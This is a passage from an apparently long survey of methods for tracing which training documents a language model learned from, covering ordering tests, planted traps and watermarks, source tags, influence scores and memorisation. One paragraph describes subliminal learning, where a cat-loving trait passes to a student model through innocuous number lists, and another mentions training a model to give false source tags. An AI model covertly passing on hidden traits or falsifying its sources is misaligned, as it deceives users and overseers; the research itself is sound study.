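The developer takes a sample of its training texts and notes when each appeared in training. It then measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text, usually subtracting an unrelated reference model's score, and calculates the rank correlation between the result and the text's position in training. If the suspect descends from the developer's model, later texts should tend to score higher. Otherwise there should be no correlation, because the developer shuffled the texts at random. That is true whatever the texts are about, and even if the suspect trained on the same texts in a different order.

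The false-positive rate is therefore known exactly. For a small correlation *r* over *n* texts, the test statistic is approximately:

*t* = *r* × √*n*

A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts gives *t* = 1, which an unrelated model would reach by chance about 16% of the time. The same correlation over a million texts gives *t* = 10, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ by chance. Most of the correlations Kuditipudi and colleagues found were between 0.001 and 0.1. Such small values fit the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, in which documents inserted late were only slightly easier to detect at the end of the stage than those inserted early.

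Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. The *p*-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also suggested that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, was trained on the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

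The test can work on text alone, though this is harder. One version counts the short phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data, and it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the developer's training run on reshuffled data and checks whether the text is more probable under the model trained in the original order. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median *p*-value of about 0.001, though the results varied widely.

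All of this requires the developer's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could verify the result. Unlike a comparison of two models' outputs, the test isn't distorted by similar training data.

A positive result links a model to a particular training run, so model A's developer could use the test to show that a competitor had fine-tuned model A. It is less clear whether the test would detect model B, which learned only from some of model A's answers, because the fine-tuned models in the experiment started from their parent's weights. The evidence comes from the order of thousands of unrelated texts, so the test can't identify the page from which model A learned the date 1874.

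## Marking and recording sources in advance

The palimpsestic test has an exact false-positive rate because the developer shuffled the training texts at random. The owner of a text can also get a test with an exact rate by adding a randomly chosen mark to the text before publishing it.

Marking and recording sources in advance can avoid the uncertain estimates that reconstruction depends on, such as how often scribes make a particular error or how a model would have scored a text it had never seen. A text's owner who picks a mark at random can calculate the chance of a false accusation. A developer who keeps a full list of its training pages can look a page up instead of running a statistical test. Such marks and lists are easy to create before training but often impossible to recover afterwards.

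### Traps and lotteries

Mapmakers have long planted marks of this kind. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, mention fictitious streets and towns on maps and made-up names in dictionaries. If a rival's map includes the same fictitious street, the rival almost certainly copied it, because the street is an error that the first mapmaker made on purpose and that someone else is very unlikely to make independently. But a language model trained on a text with such a mark might never reproduce it, so the text's owner needs a more sensitive test.

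Suppose the county archive writes down 1,000 nine-digit codes, picks one at random and hides it in its web pages, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. The archive keeps the other 999 codes private and decides in advance to claim a match only if the published code is among the ten on which the model has the lowest loss. When model A comes out, the archive measures the model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them.

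false-positive rate = places that count as a match ÷ number of possible codes = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

Model A may find some codes, such as 123456789, easier to predict than others, but that doesn't affect the calculation. If the model never trained on the published code, the lottery still had a 1% chance of drawing one of the ten lowest-ranked codes. The archive doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who rejected ordinary membership tests as proof, accept this one for that reason. In their example, a news site gives each article a random nine-digit identifier. Because there are a billion possible codes, the site would estimate an identifier's rank from a random sample of them.

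The calculation fails if the owner doesn't choose the mark at random, or if the mark spreads separately from the text. If the archive had used a memorable phrase, newspapers might have quoted it, and model A could have learned it from them. A meaningless code that only crawlers see avoids most of this problem. Another site could still copy the archive's page with the code in it, so a match shows that the model trained on the archive's version of the text, but not where the crawler found it. An archive that tests 100 unrelated models at a 1% false-positive rate should expect one false match.

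### How often a model has to see the mark

A test with few false positives may still miss most of the models that trained on the text. Meeus and colleagues measured how often this happens by planting traps in thousands of out-of-copyright books. The books went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Each trap was a passage of generated text, repeated at random points in one book. The table gives the AUC for telling planted traps from similar passages that the model had never seen.

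| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with very many copies worked even moderately well, and the model trained on each copy twice. But two earlier methods could barely detect the books without traps, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. Traps made of more surprising text were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 for the longest traps with the most copies. A news site could hide 1,000 copies of an odd passage across its articles, whereas no author would print it that many times in a novel. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that the type of crawler Common Crawl uses collected it.

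Marks can be detected from fewer copies in larger models. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for marks already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The marks were hashes, long strings of apparently random characters that identify a file and that programmers often post. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same length. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Some of the longest, with 128 characters, gave a very strong signal after only 12 occurrences. Two others gave a weak signal despite many occurrences, because most of these were in a single document.

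BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on roughly an eighth as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. In smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues found that marks are harder to detect with more training data and easier to detect in larger models. The figure of 90 may therefore not hold for recent models, which train on far more text than BLOOM.

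Repetition also makes a mark easy to remove, because developers often delete repeated passages of 50 or more tokens to save computing and improve the model. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) avoided this by varying the copies. They planted ten copies of a 100-token trap in text used to fine-tune CroissantLLM. Four evenly spaced changes to such a trap are enough to leave no identical run of 50 tokens. Identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and copies with four tokens changed gave 0.87. A single copy gave only 0.59, so the model had evidently combined what it learned from the slightly different versions.

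An invented fact can vary even more, because each document can state it in different words. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, made up a dish called Heritage Pie and drew its country of origin and ingredients at random from lists. They had a language model write many different passages about the pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. To test a model, they compared its loss on these facts with its loss on 1,000 versions with other countries and ingredients. A model with 160 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, reliably had a lower loss on the invented facts once the data included 256 such passages. The passages also passed filters that caught repeated text.

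An auditor can test for this mark without access to probabilities, by asking the model where Heritage Pie comes from. But the mark works by teaching the model something false, which the model may repeat to people who have nothing to do with the audit. A publisher that planted enough invented facts would deliberately cause the same problem that the blogger caused by accident.

### Rewording as a mark

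Owners can also mark a text by rewording it. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a method, STAMP, in which a language model rewrites every document several times, each time with a different secret key. For each token the model writes, the key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the program makes the green ones slightly more likely. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model trained on the published version should predict it better than the private ones, although they all mean the same thing.

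Rastogi and colleagues marked the questions in four sets of exam-style questions and mixed them into 6.7 billion tokens of web text. Each question appeared once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the total. They then continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on this text. Their method, STAMP, gave *p*-values between 0.0007 and 0.0000066 for the four sets, while ordinary membership tests did no better than guessing. STAMP can work when each question appears only once because it adds up small differences over hundreds of questions. A set of 600 was enough for a *p*-value of about 0.001. Researchers also reviewed reworded versions of 40 abstracts from their own papers. They accepted or preferred the reworded version of 28, asked for minor edits to 11 and wanted major changes to one.

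STAMP's *p*-values are less trustworthy than they look. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, applied STAMP to models that had never trained on the marked questions and repeated the test with 1,000 random draws of keys. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate reached 15.8%. STAMP treats each question as independent evidence, but a model may assign higher probability to the words that the published key favours even without having trained on them. This shifts the result for every question in the same direction, so adding more questions doesn't cancel it out. A new key for each document, which Rastogi and colleagues allow, might reduce the problem.

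Huang and colleagues propose marking a text by drawing 250 pairs of common words at random and editing the text so that the two words in each pair occur together more often. For example, they changed "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" to "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?", which adds the pair "found" and "scientists". They then ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check which pairs occur together unusually often.

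Suppose 2% of all possible pairs show the effect. An unrelated model should then show it in about 5 of the 250 secret pairs. If a model shows it in 15, the chance of getting that many from a random draw of pairs is about 1 in 5,000. The test needs only text, and Huang and colleagues prove that its false-positive rate can't exceed the chosen limit, however the model was trained.

The test detected the mark in 58 of 60 models that had been fine-tuned on the marked questions three times over, compared with 36 for the best rival that also needs only text. When the marked text was 3.3% of the fine-tuning data, the typical result was still significant for all four types of model, but at 0.7% only for the two larger ones. Another test on fine-tuned models, in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), had less than a 1% chance of missing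 a mark placed in 30 documents. These results are only weak evidence about pretraining, where an owner's text would be a far smaller share of the data.

A developer can rewrite the text to remove marks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no mark can survive unlimited rewriting. Marks also don't help with text that its owner has already published unmarked. A code in the tourist page could show that model A trained on the page, but not that it learned the date there.

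### Training a model to name its sources

Developers have more options than owners because they control the training. Khalifa and colleagues introduced source-aware training in 2024, in which each document has its own identifier. The model first learns to associate the identifier with the document's contents, then learns to give the identifier when someone asks for a source. In tests on synthetic data, the method depended on showing the model varied versions of the documents.

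DebugLM, from Mo and colleagues, uses one tag for each dataset instead. The training program presents every example in two forms. One is an ordinary question and answer, and the other adds a debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Users who leave out the marker get a normal answer, while developers who include it also get a tag. Mo and colleagues compared the tags with methods that guess the dataset from the finished answer. The figures are the percentages of correct guesses, averaged over the five datasets.

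| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 search | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Embeddings | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Longest shared sequence of words | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DebugLM's tags | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0 | 98.6 |

The comparison with BM25 makes DebugLM look better than it should. BM25 scored 0% on a set of multiple-choice questions, where the answers contain almost nothing for a word search to match, and 15% on a set about common misconceptions. On the other three datasets it scored between 79% and 96%. The separate classifier did better than DebugLM even though it had no access to the model's internals. The five datasets cover subjects as different as medical advice and invented novelists, so a correct tag may show only that the model classified the subject correctly.

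Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect something deeper. When they turned open questions from two datasets into multiple-choice ones, the tags stayed accurate while the search methods became far less accurate. But the search methods had only the letter of the chosen answer to search with, while the model still had the question. The tags were also correct for every new question about the invented novelists, but a model could achieve this by recognising their names.

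Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the tag depends on how the model reached its answer. Mo and colleagues trained models on facts from separately tagged sources, then asked questions that required two sources at once. Over ten attempts at each question, both correct tags appeared at least once in more than 99% of cases, but the answers were correct only 30% of the time for one model and 21% for the other. The models could therefore usually give the right tags even when they answered incorrectly. The scoring was lenient, since a wrong tag among the ten attempts didn't count against the model.

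A learned tag is therefore another output that may be wrong. It can still be evidence if the developer has measured its error rate on similar questions. An auditor could test the tag more directly by retraining the model without the tagged dataset and checking whether the answer changes. The error rate covers only what the developer tagged. Mo and colleagues started from models that had already trained on trillions of untagged tokens, so the error rate would not apply to a tag on an answer about the stone bridge. They also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

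### Retrieval logs and citations

When a system fetches documents before it answers, its operator can save the query, the passages and the time. This log records what the model received, whereas a citation is part of what the model wrote. Experiments by Abbas and colleagues and by Khan and Bhuyan showed that a cited passage can contain a claim even if the model did not get the claim from it.

The log has the opposite limitation, because it may include many passages that the model ignored. But a complete log lets an auditor apply Abbas and colleagues' test to a real answer. If a chatbot received the tourist page before it gave 1874 as the opening date, the auditor can change the date to 1901 throughout the saved passages and ask again with everything else unchanged. The operator must also have saved the exact version of the model and its settings, since a later version may behave differently.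 Repeating one answer takes very little computation compared with retraining a model to measure a document's influence.

### What developers must disclose

Major developers mostly keep the sources of their training data secret, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, but two laws now require them to publish some information about it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that put general-purpose models on the market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. For models put on the market before the duty began, companies have until 2 August 2027.

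In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and describe licensed, user-provided and synthetic data. For text scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the collection period. The summary must also state whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

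Neither summary would settle the question about the bridge. A small town's tourist site is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains, and the EU list doesn't name individual pages. A Californian summary could describe the whole crawl in a sentence. Model B's developer might disclose that it used synthetic data, but that wouldn't show which web pages model A's error came from. The summaries are more useful for confirming that a developer used a site. A publisher whose domain is on the EU list no longer needs a membership test to show this, though it may need one for a particular article.

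### When the records are missing or wrong

The strongest objection to planning ahead is that most of the evidence people now want concerns text and models that already exist. Nobody put a code in the blogger's page in 2009, and a developer that discarded its crawl can't create a complete record of it today. In such cases an auditor has to use reconstruction, however uncertain it is.

For future models, a developer could keep a more detailed record by saving the address, collection date and hash of every page. It could then check whether a given copy of a page was in the corpus. But such a record can leave out data that came from a supplier, from another model's outputs or from a hurried change to the fine-tuning set.

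The developer also writes the record, so outsiders need some way to check it. They can use the palimpsestic test, which cast doubt on the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped.

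## Do matching text and causal influence point to the same documents?

Matching text and causal influence often point to different documents. An auditor with model A's full corpus could search it for pages that give 1874 as the bridge's opening date, or estimate which pages made the model more likely to give that date. If both methods returned the same pages, the auditor could skip the influence calculation, which can take days, and just run the search, which takes seconds. Experiments so far give little support for that shortcut, although they also give reasons to distrust some influence scores.

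### Pages that state a fact and pages that change the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text and traced 5,415 facts through all of them. Each fact was an unfinished sentence with its correct ending, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". They compared TrackStar, their own influence method, with BM25 and an embedding search.

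They judged each method's top ten passages in two ways. First, they had a second model check whether any of the passages stated the fact. This model was wrong about 12% of the time when checked by hand. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much more probable the correct ending became.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the correct ending |
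| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar at finding passages that change the answer. The second measure suits TrackStar because it records the effect of one small training step, which depends largely on the gradients that TrackStar compares. It also measures what a passage adds to a finished model, so if model A learned the date from the tourist page early in training, another step on that page might change very little.

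For facts with between 100 and 1,000 relevant passages in the corpus, nearly 40% of the passages TrackStar chose stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of one of the names in the fact. Some passages only gave grounds for a guess. For example, one said that a man was born in Amsterdam, which supported the answer that his native language was Dutch. Others were apparently noise, such as the blurb for a podcast about comics that was TrackStar's first choice for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

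Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers, which are closer to the bridge problem. TrackStar found a passage supporting the wrong answer in 28.5% of these cases, and many of those answers were acceptable (for example, the model had called the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor). More often, the influential passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. But TrackStar also misses supporting passages for many correct answers, so its failure to find a page with the wrong date would be weak evidence that no such page exists.

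The documents TrackStar picked as influential stated the fact more often as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more text. The gap between matching text and causal influence may therefore be smaller in today's largest models.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared in that question's 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% of the time for the 35-billion-parameter one.

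Those two figures are weaker evidence of a divergence than they seem. The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, so a page with the answer may have been outside it. The models also answered half of the factual questions incorrectly, and a page with the right answer would not necessarily support a wrong one. The larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

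The mathematical questions are better evidence. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found documents containing steps of the answers to 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but none of those documents were among the 500 most influential. Documents about the method ranked much higher. For each of the 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included a formula or code for calculating slopes. A search for the numbers in the question would not find code that uses variables such as x1 and y1 in their place. Even for factual questions, some influential documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, which a search for English words could easily miss.

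### Removing the text and retraining

Neither team retrained its models from scratch without the documents in question, so neither could be sure which documents had mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem in their November 2026 experiment, which covered both facts and grammar. They retrained without the relevant sentences and traced only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong.

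For grammar, a model had to give "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself". For a fact such as the capital of France, it had to rank the right answer first in three phrasings. To remove that fact, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both Paris and France. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table's last three columns give the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the removed pattern or fact, for the models trained on the most text.

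| Removed from the corpus | Change in accuracy, 68 million training tokens | Change in accuracy, largest corpus | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There are few cars" | −23.2 points | −6.8 points | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words such as "anymore" | −16.0 | −32.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?" | −9.2 | −14.2 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | +3.6 | −25.1 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
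| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | – | −3.7 | lower | 35 | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | −3.2 | lower | 26 | lower |

(The largest corpus was 5.6 billion tokens, or 4.8 billion for Wikipedia.)

K-FAC did better on grammar, but TrackStar did slightly better on facts. Even 26% is far better than chance, because the few sentences about each fact were mixed with 5 million others. More training text didn't generally make the removed sentences easier to recover. For reflexives, the scores were more accurate in models trained on less text. The amount of training text made only a modest difference for the other patterns.

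BM25 did surprisingly well on a causal test. Its top ten sentences for reflexives all contained one, and it did as well as K-FAC on questions such as "Which girls ran?". It did worse on the rest, but the test put it at a disadvantage on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France" to search for. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, so the test doesn't overturn the result from Chang and colleagues.

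Removing facts was also much harder than removing grammar. Of the facts it had a fair chance to learn, the full Wikipedia model got 659 right, and the filtered model still got 398 of those right. The filter may have missed some ways of naming a person or place, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related text. The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers: with Warsaw removed, the model may be more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once and with the data in different orders, so chance could explain some of the gains and some of the 261 losses. If a fact was lost by chance, we have no reason to expect influence scores to identify the removed sentences.

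The sentences that ranked highly for facts suggest another problem, since many named only half of the fact. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one half (Paris, say) and 19% named both. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their own scaling, which gives every sentence's gradient the same size and so exaggerates the effect of a single name in a very short sentence.

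An auditor could do the same for the bridge, subtracting each page's influence on "1847" from its influence on "1874". The subtraction made little difference to the ranking for facts, but it was essential for reflexives and words such as "anymore".

### Influence without a textual trace

Some text affects a model's answers but contains nothing that a search would match to them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai and colleagues set aside the Wikipedia sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern, then retrained a model without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They repeated this for 15 patterns and five models, keeping the starting weights and data order the same in each comparison.

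Removing the sentences chosen for a pattern lowered the models' accuracy on that pattern by 3 to 44 points more (median about 12) than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 had a smaller effect. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

One test was whether "Samuel has discussed her" or "Samuel has discussed herself" could follow "Carla had explained that". The influential sentences included "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him", which has a similar structure but shares almost no words with the test sentences. Other cases are less clear, because for some patterns the filter removed only sentences with the nouns used in the test. "Those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence for "this sketch", although both follow the same rule.

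For the five patterns common enough to test, removing the influential sentences also did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. The comparison favors the influential sentences, because the researchers chose them for their influence and chose the others at random.

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, with answers such as "Purrfect!" A search for "cat" would find nothing in the lists, even though training on them had changed the student.

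It isn't clear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a Qwen model, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in a Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check that explanation for its models. Also, a fondness for cats is a general disposition, so these experiments don't show that model A could pass the date 1874 to model B through lists of numbers.

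### Choosing the method that suits the claim

When the wording offers no clue, an auditor has to rely on an estimate of influence, and different methods can give very different estimates. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026). The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words (one of the paper's examples of this last type was OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches). Each method scored the same 1,000 training documents for every test example.

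Rankings from methods that used different kinds of information had little in common. Gradient similarity and a Hessian-based influence function also gave almost unrelated rankings, although both work from gradients. Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among methods that used different kinds of information, only pairings of shared words with embeddings exceeded 65% accuracy. Gradient similarity predicted the Hessian-based method's ordering of pairs well, despite the mismatch in their full rankings.

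A manual check showed that BM25 often grouped examples because they shared a standard instruction. Gradients and embeddings sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, though the two subjects have little in common. The experiment can't show which method was right, because it didn't include retraining to measure the true effects. The documents were also selected at random, so many probably had little effect on the answer, and the methods could rank them differently without missing an important source.

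Still, when methods give different results, each side in a dispute can choose the one that favors it. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. A publisher could present the method that ranks its pages highest, and the developer could present the one that ranks them lowest. Suppose each of four independent methods has a 5% chance of wrongly implicating a page. Someone who tries all four has about a 19% chance of getting at least one false result (1 − 0.95⁴). Naming the method before anyone sees the results would remove this advantage.

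### Do the methods answer different questions?

Defenders of both approaches can reply that the lists differ because the methods address different questions. Worledge and colleagues had already distinguished documents that support a claim from documents that caused the model to make it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also distinguish among causal questions. They treat removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing part of the training mixture as different interventions, and argue that an estimate of one intervention's effect doesn't justify a conclusion about another's.

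This reply explains much of what Chang and colleagues found. BM25 is the better tool for a town that wants a list of pages to correct, regardless of how those pages affected the model. TrackStar's lower score on that task doesn't mean it estimates influence badly.

But the reply can't explain why GradSim and K-FAC disagree. Both estimate the effect of removing a sentence, yet reflexives made up 12% of one method's top ten and 30% of the other's. The podcast about comics also remains an implausible source for the founding of Cadillac.

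Influence scores can also reflect matching text more than cause. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents behind a small model's toxic output. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, partly because harmless documents had scored higher for sharing function words with the toxic text. When the researchers corrected for this and targeted about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

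If matching text and causal influence measure different things, removing influential pages that don't state a claim should still change the model's answer. Dai and colleagues confirmed this for grammar. For facts, the evidence is indirect. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Nadkarni and colleagues, who found that deleting just the sentences with both names only partly suppressed the learning of facts. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also deleted many sentences with one name, but they made both deletions in the same step, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

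### An experiment to settle it

The question of which pages state a claim needs no retraining. People can read each method's top results and count how many do.

To find out which method better identifies causes, researchers would have to remove the pages each one identifies. They could start with several hundred claims a model makes, including false ones such as the bridge's date, and settle the methods in advance. For each claim, they would form three groups of equal size: pages that state it, influential pages that don't, and random pages of similar length and subject. They would then train many new models, each time removing one randomly chosen group for every claim, and record how often the models still make each claim.

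| Pages removed | Result if text search is a good guide to cause | Result if influence scores add something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages that state the claim | The model usually drops the claim | The model often keeps the claim |
| Influential pages that don't state it | Same effect as removing random pages | Larger effect than removing random pages |

If both kinds of page turn out to matter, further runs could remove them together to measure how much of the claim's support they jointly account for. Repeating each removal with different random seeds would show how many claims disappear by chance. Copies of the same page should go into one group.

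This is practical for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million parameters in about 5,700 processor-hours. But the result might not carry over to model A, since the documents TrackStar chose stated the fact more often when the model was larger. Model A's developer could run a partial check by continuing training from a version saved midway, without the pages. That would take much less computing than starting again, but it couldn't remove what the model had already learned from those pages.

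## Can the evidence single out one source?

Usually the evidence can't single out one source. A training corpus tends to contain many versions of the same text, and most methods respond to all of them together. These methods can show that a model learned from a family of similar documents, but not which one. Editors face much the same problem when the exemplar, the book a scribe copied from, no longer exists.

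### When the exemplar is lost

Occasionally an editor can identify the exact copy. One manuscript of the *Discourses* of Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher, has an ink smudge over part of a page, and the other manuscripts have gaps at that point. Sellars, in *Transmission of Stoic Texts*, explains that editors concluded from this that all the others descend from the smudged one, directly or through other copies. The manuscript is now in Oxford, where the catalogue entry, Bodleian Libraries' *Arrian on Epictetus*, calls it the archetype of all existing manuscripts. (Arrian was the pupil who wrote the *Discourses* down.)

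The argument works because the smudged manuscript survives. Without it, editors could infer only that some lost book had been damaged at that point. The University of Zurich's *Hyparchetype* defines a hyparchetype, the lost ancestor of a group of manuscripts, as a state of the text. An editor can often recover much of the lost book's text, but not where the book was or how many copies separated it from the survivors. According to a University of Helsinki guide, a lot of mixed descent may make it impossible to reconstruct an archetype at all.

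An auditor with a full corpus has the advantage of being able to examine every candidate page, but this doesn't help if the evidence fits all of them equally well.

### Deleting a passage and training again

Researchers can test whether a particular text is the source of a passage that a model recites by deleting the text and training the model again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes such a test with four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted the memorised passages from the corpus and trained new models from scratch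 on the rest.

The mildest filter deleted a passage only where all 50 tokens occurred exactly, which removed about 0.05% of the corpus. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The strictest filter deleted any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage. It removed 31% of the corpus, and the new models still completed about 1% of the passages.

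Near-duplicates explain many of these cases. The researchers picked six of the surviving passages at random, two from each of three filters, searched the corpus for similar text, and found near-duplicates of all six. One passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quote with small differences. Another was an advertisement for an essay-writing service that appears on many pages with only the essay's title changed.

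Shorter overlaps have a similar effect. The exact filter keeps a page that quotes most of the amendment, because the page doesn't contain the same 50 tokens.

Some passages are so predictable that a model can continue them without having seen the particular page. Those that survived the strictest filter included the letters of the alphabet separated by dashes, the ten times table and a numbered list of American presidents. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced a deleted passage by anything more creative than following a pattern or piecing together similar text.

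The 40% figure would probably be lower for ordinary prose, because it covers only passages that a model had already memorised, all from the openings of web pages, where standard templates are common. The printed examples include many study guides, surname sites and slide presentations. But for the passages it covers, an auditor who found the exact text in the corpus and named it as the cause would have been wrong, since the model could recite the passage without it.

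People can also build training data deliberately so that a model completes a passage that the data never contains in full.

### Memory from many slightly different copies

How much does a slightly different copy contribute? Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this with test passages of 100 tokens. They tossed a coin to decide whether to add each passage to a model's training data, and added altered copies along with it. After training, they measured how well a membership test could pick out the added passages. They then worked out how many exact copies would have given the same result:

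value of an altered copy = equivalent number of exact copies ÷ number of altered copies

A value of 1 means that an altered copy contributes as much as an exact one. The results below are for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of one altered copy |
| --- | --- |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with others that fit the context | 0.65 |
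| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Whole passage reworded by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Whole passage reworded by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore contribute more than one exact copy. Wording mattered much more than meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which can turn a passage into nonsense, contributed more than a careful paraphrase. GPT-4o's paraphrases contributed more than Llama's, probably because they kept more of the original phrases. The three other models Shilov and colleagues tested, all small, also learned from altered copies.

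Such copies are common even in cleaned data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times and estimated that each also had about 4,000 copies with no more than 14 edits. They chose these passages because they were repeated, so an ordinary passage would have far fewer. Some near-copies come from Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which follow a template and change only the name and a few details.

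A passage in a model's output may have no single source, since the model may have memorised it from thousands of copies. An editor would call this mixed descent, though a scribe might combine only two or three manuscripts.

### Why a positive membership test may be wrong

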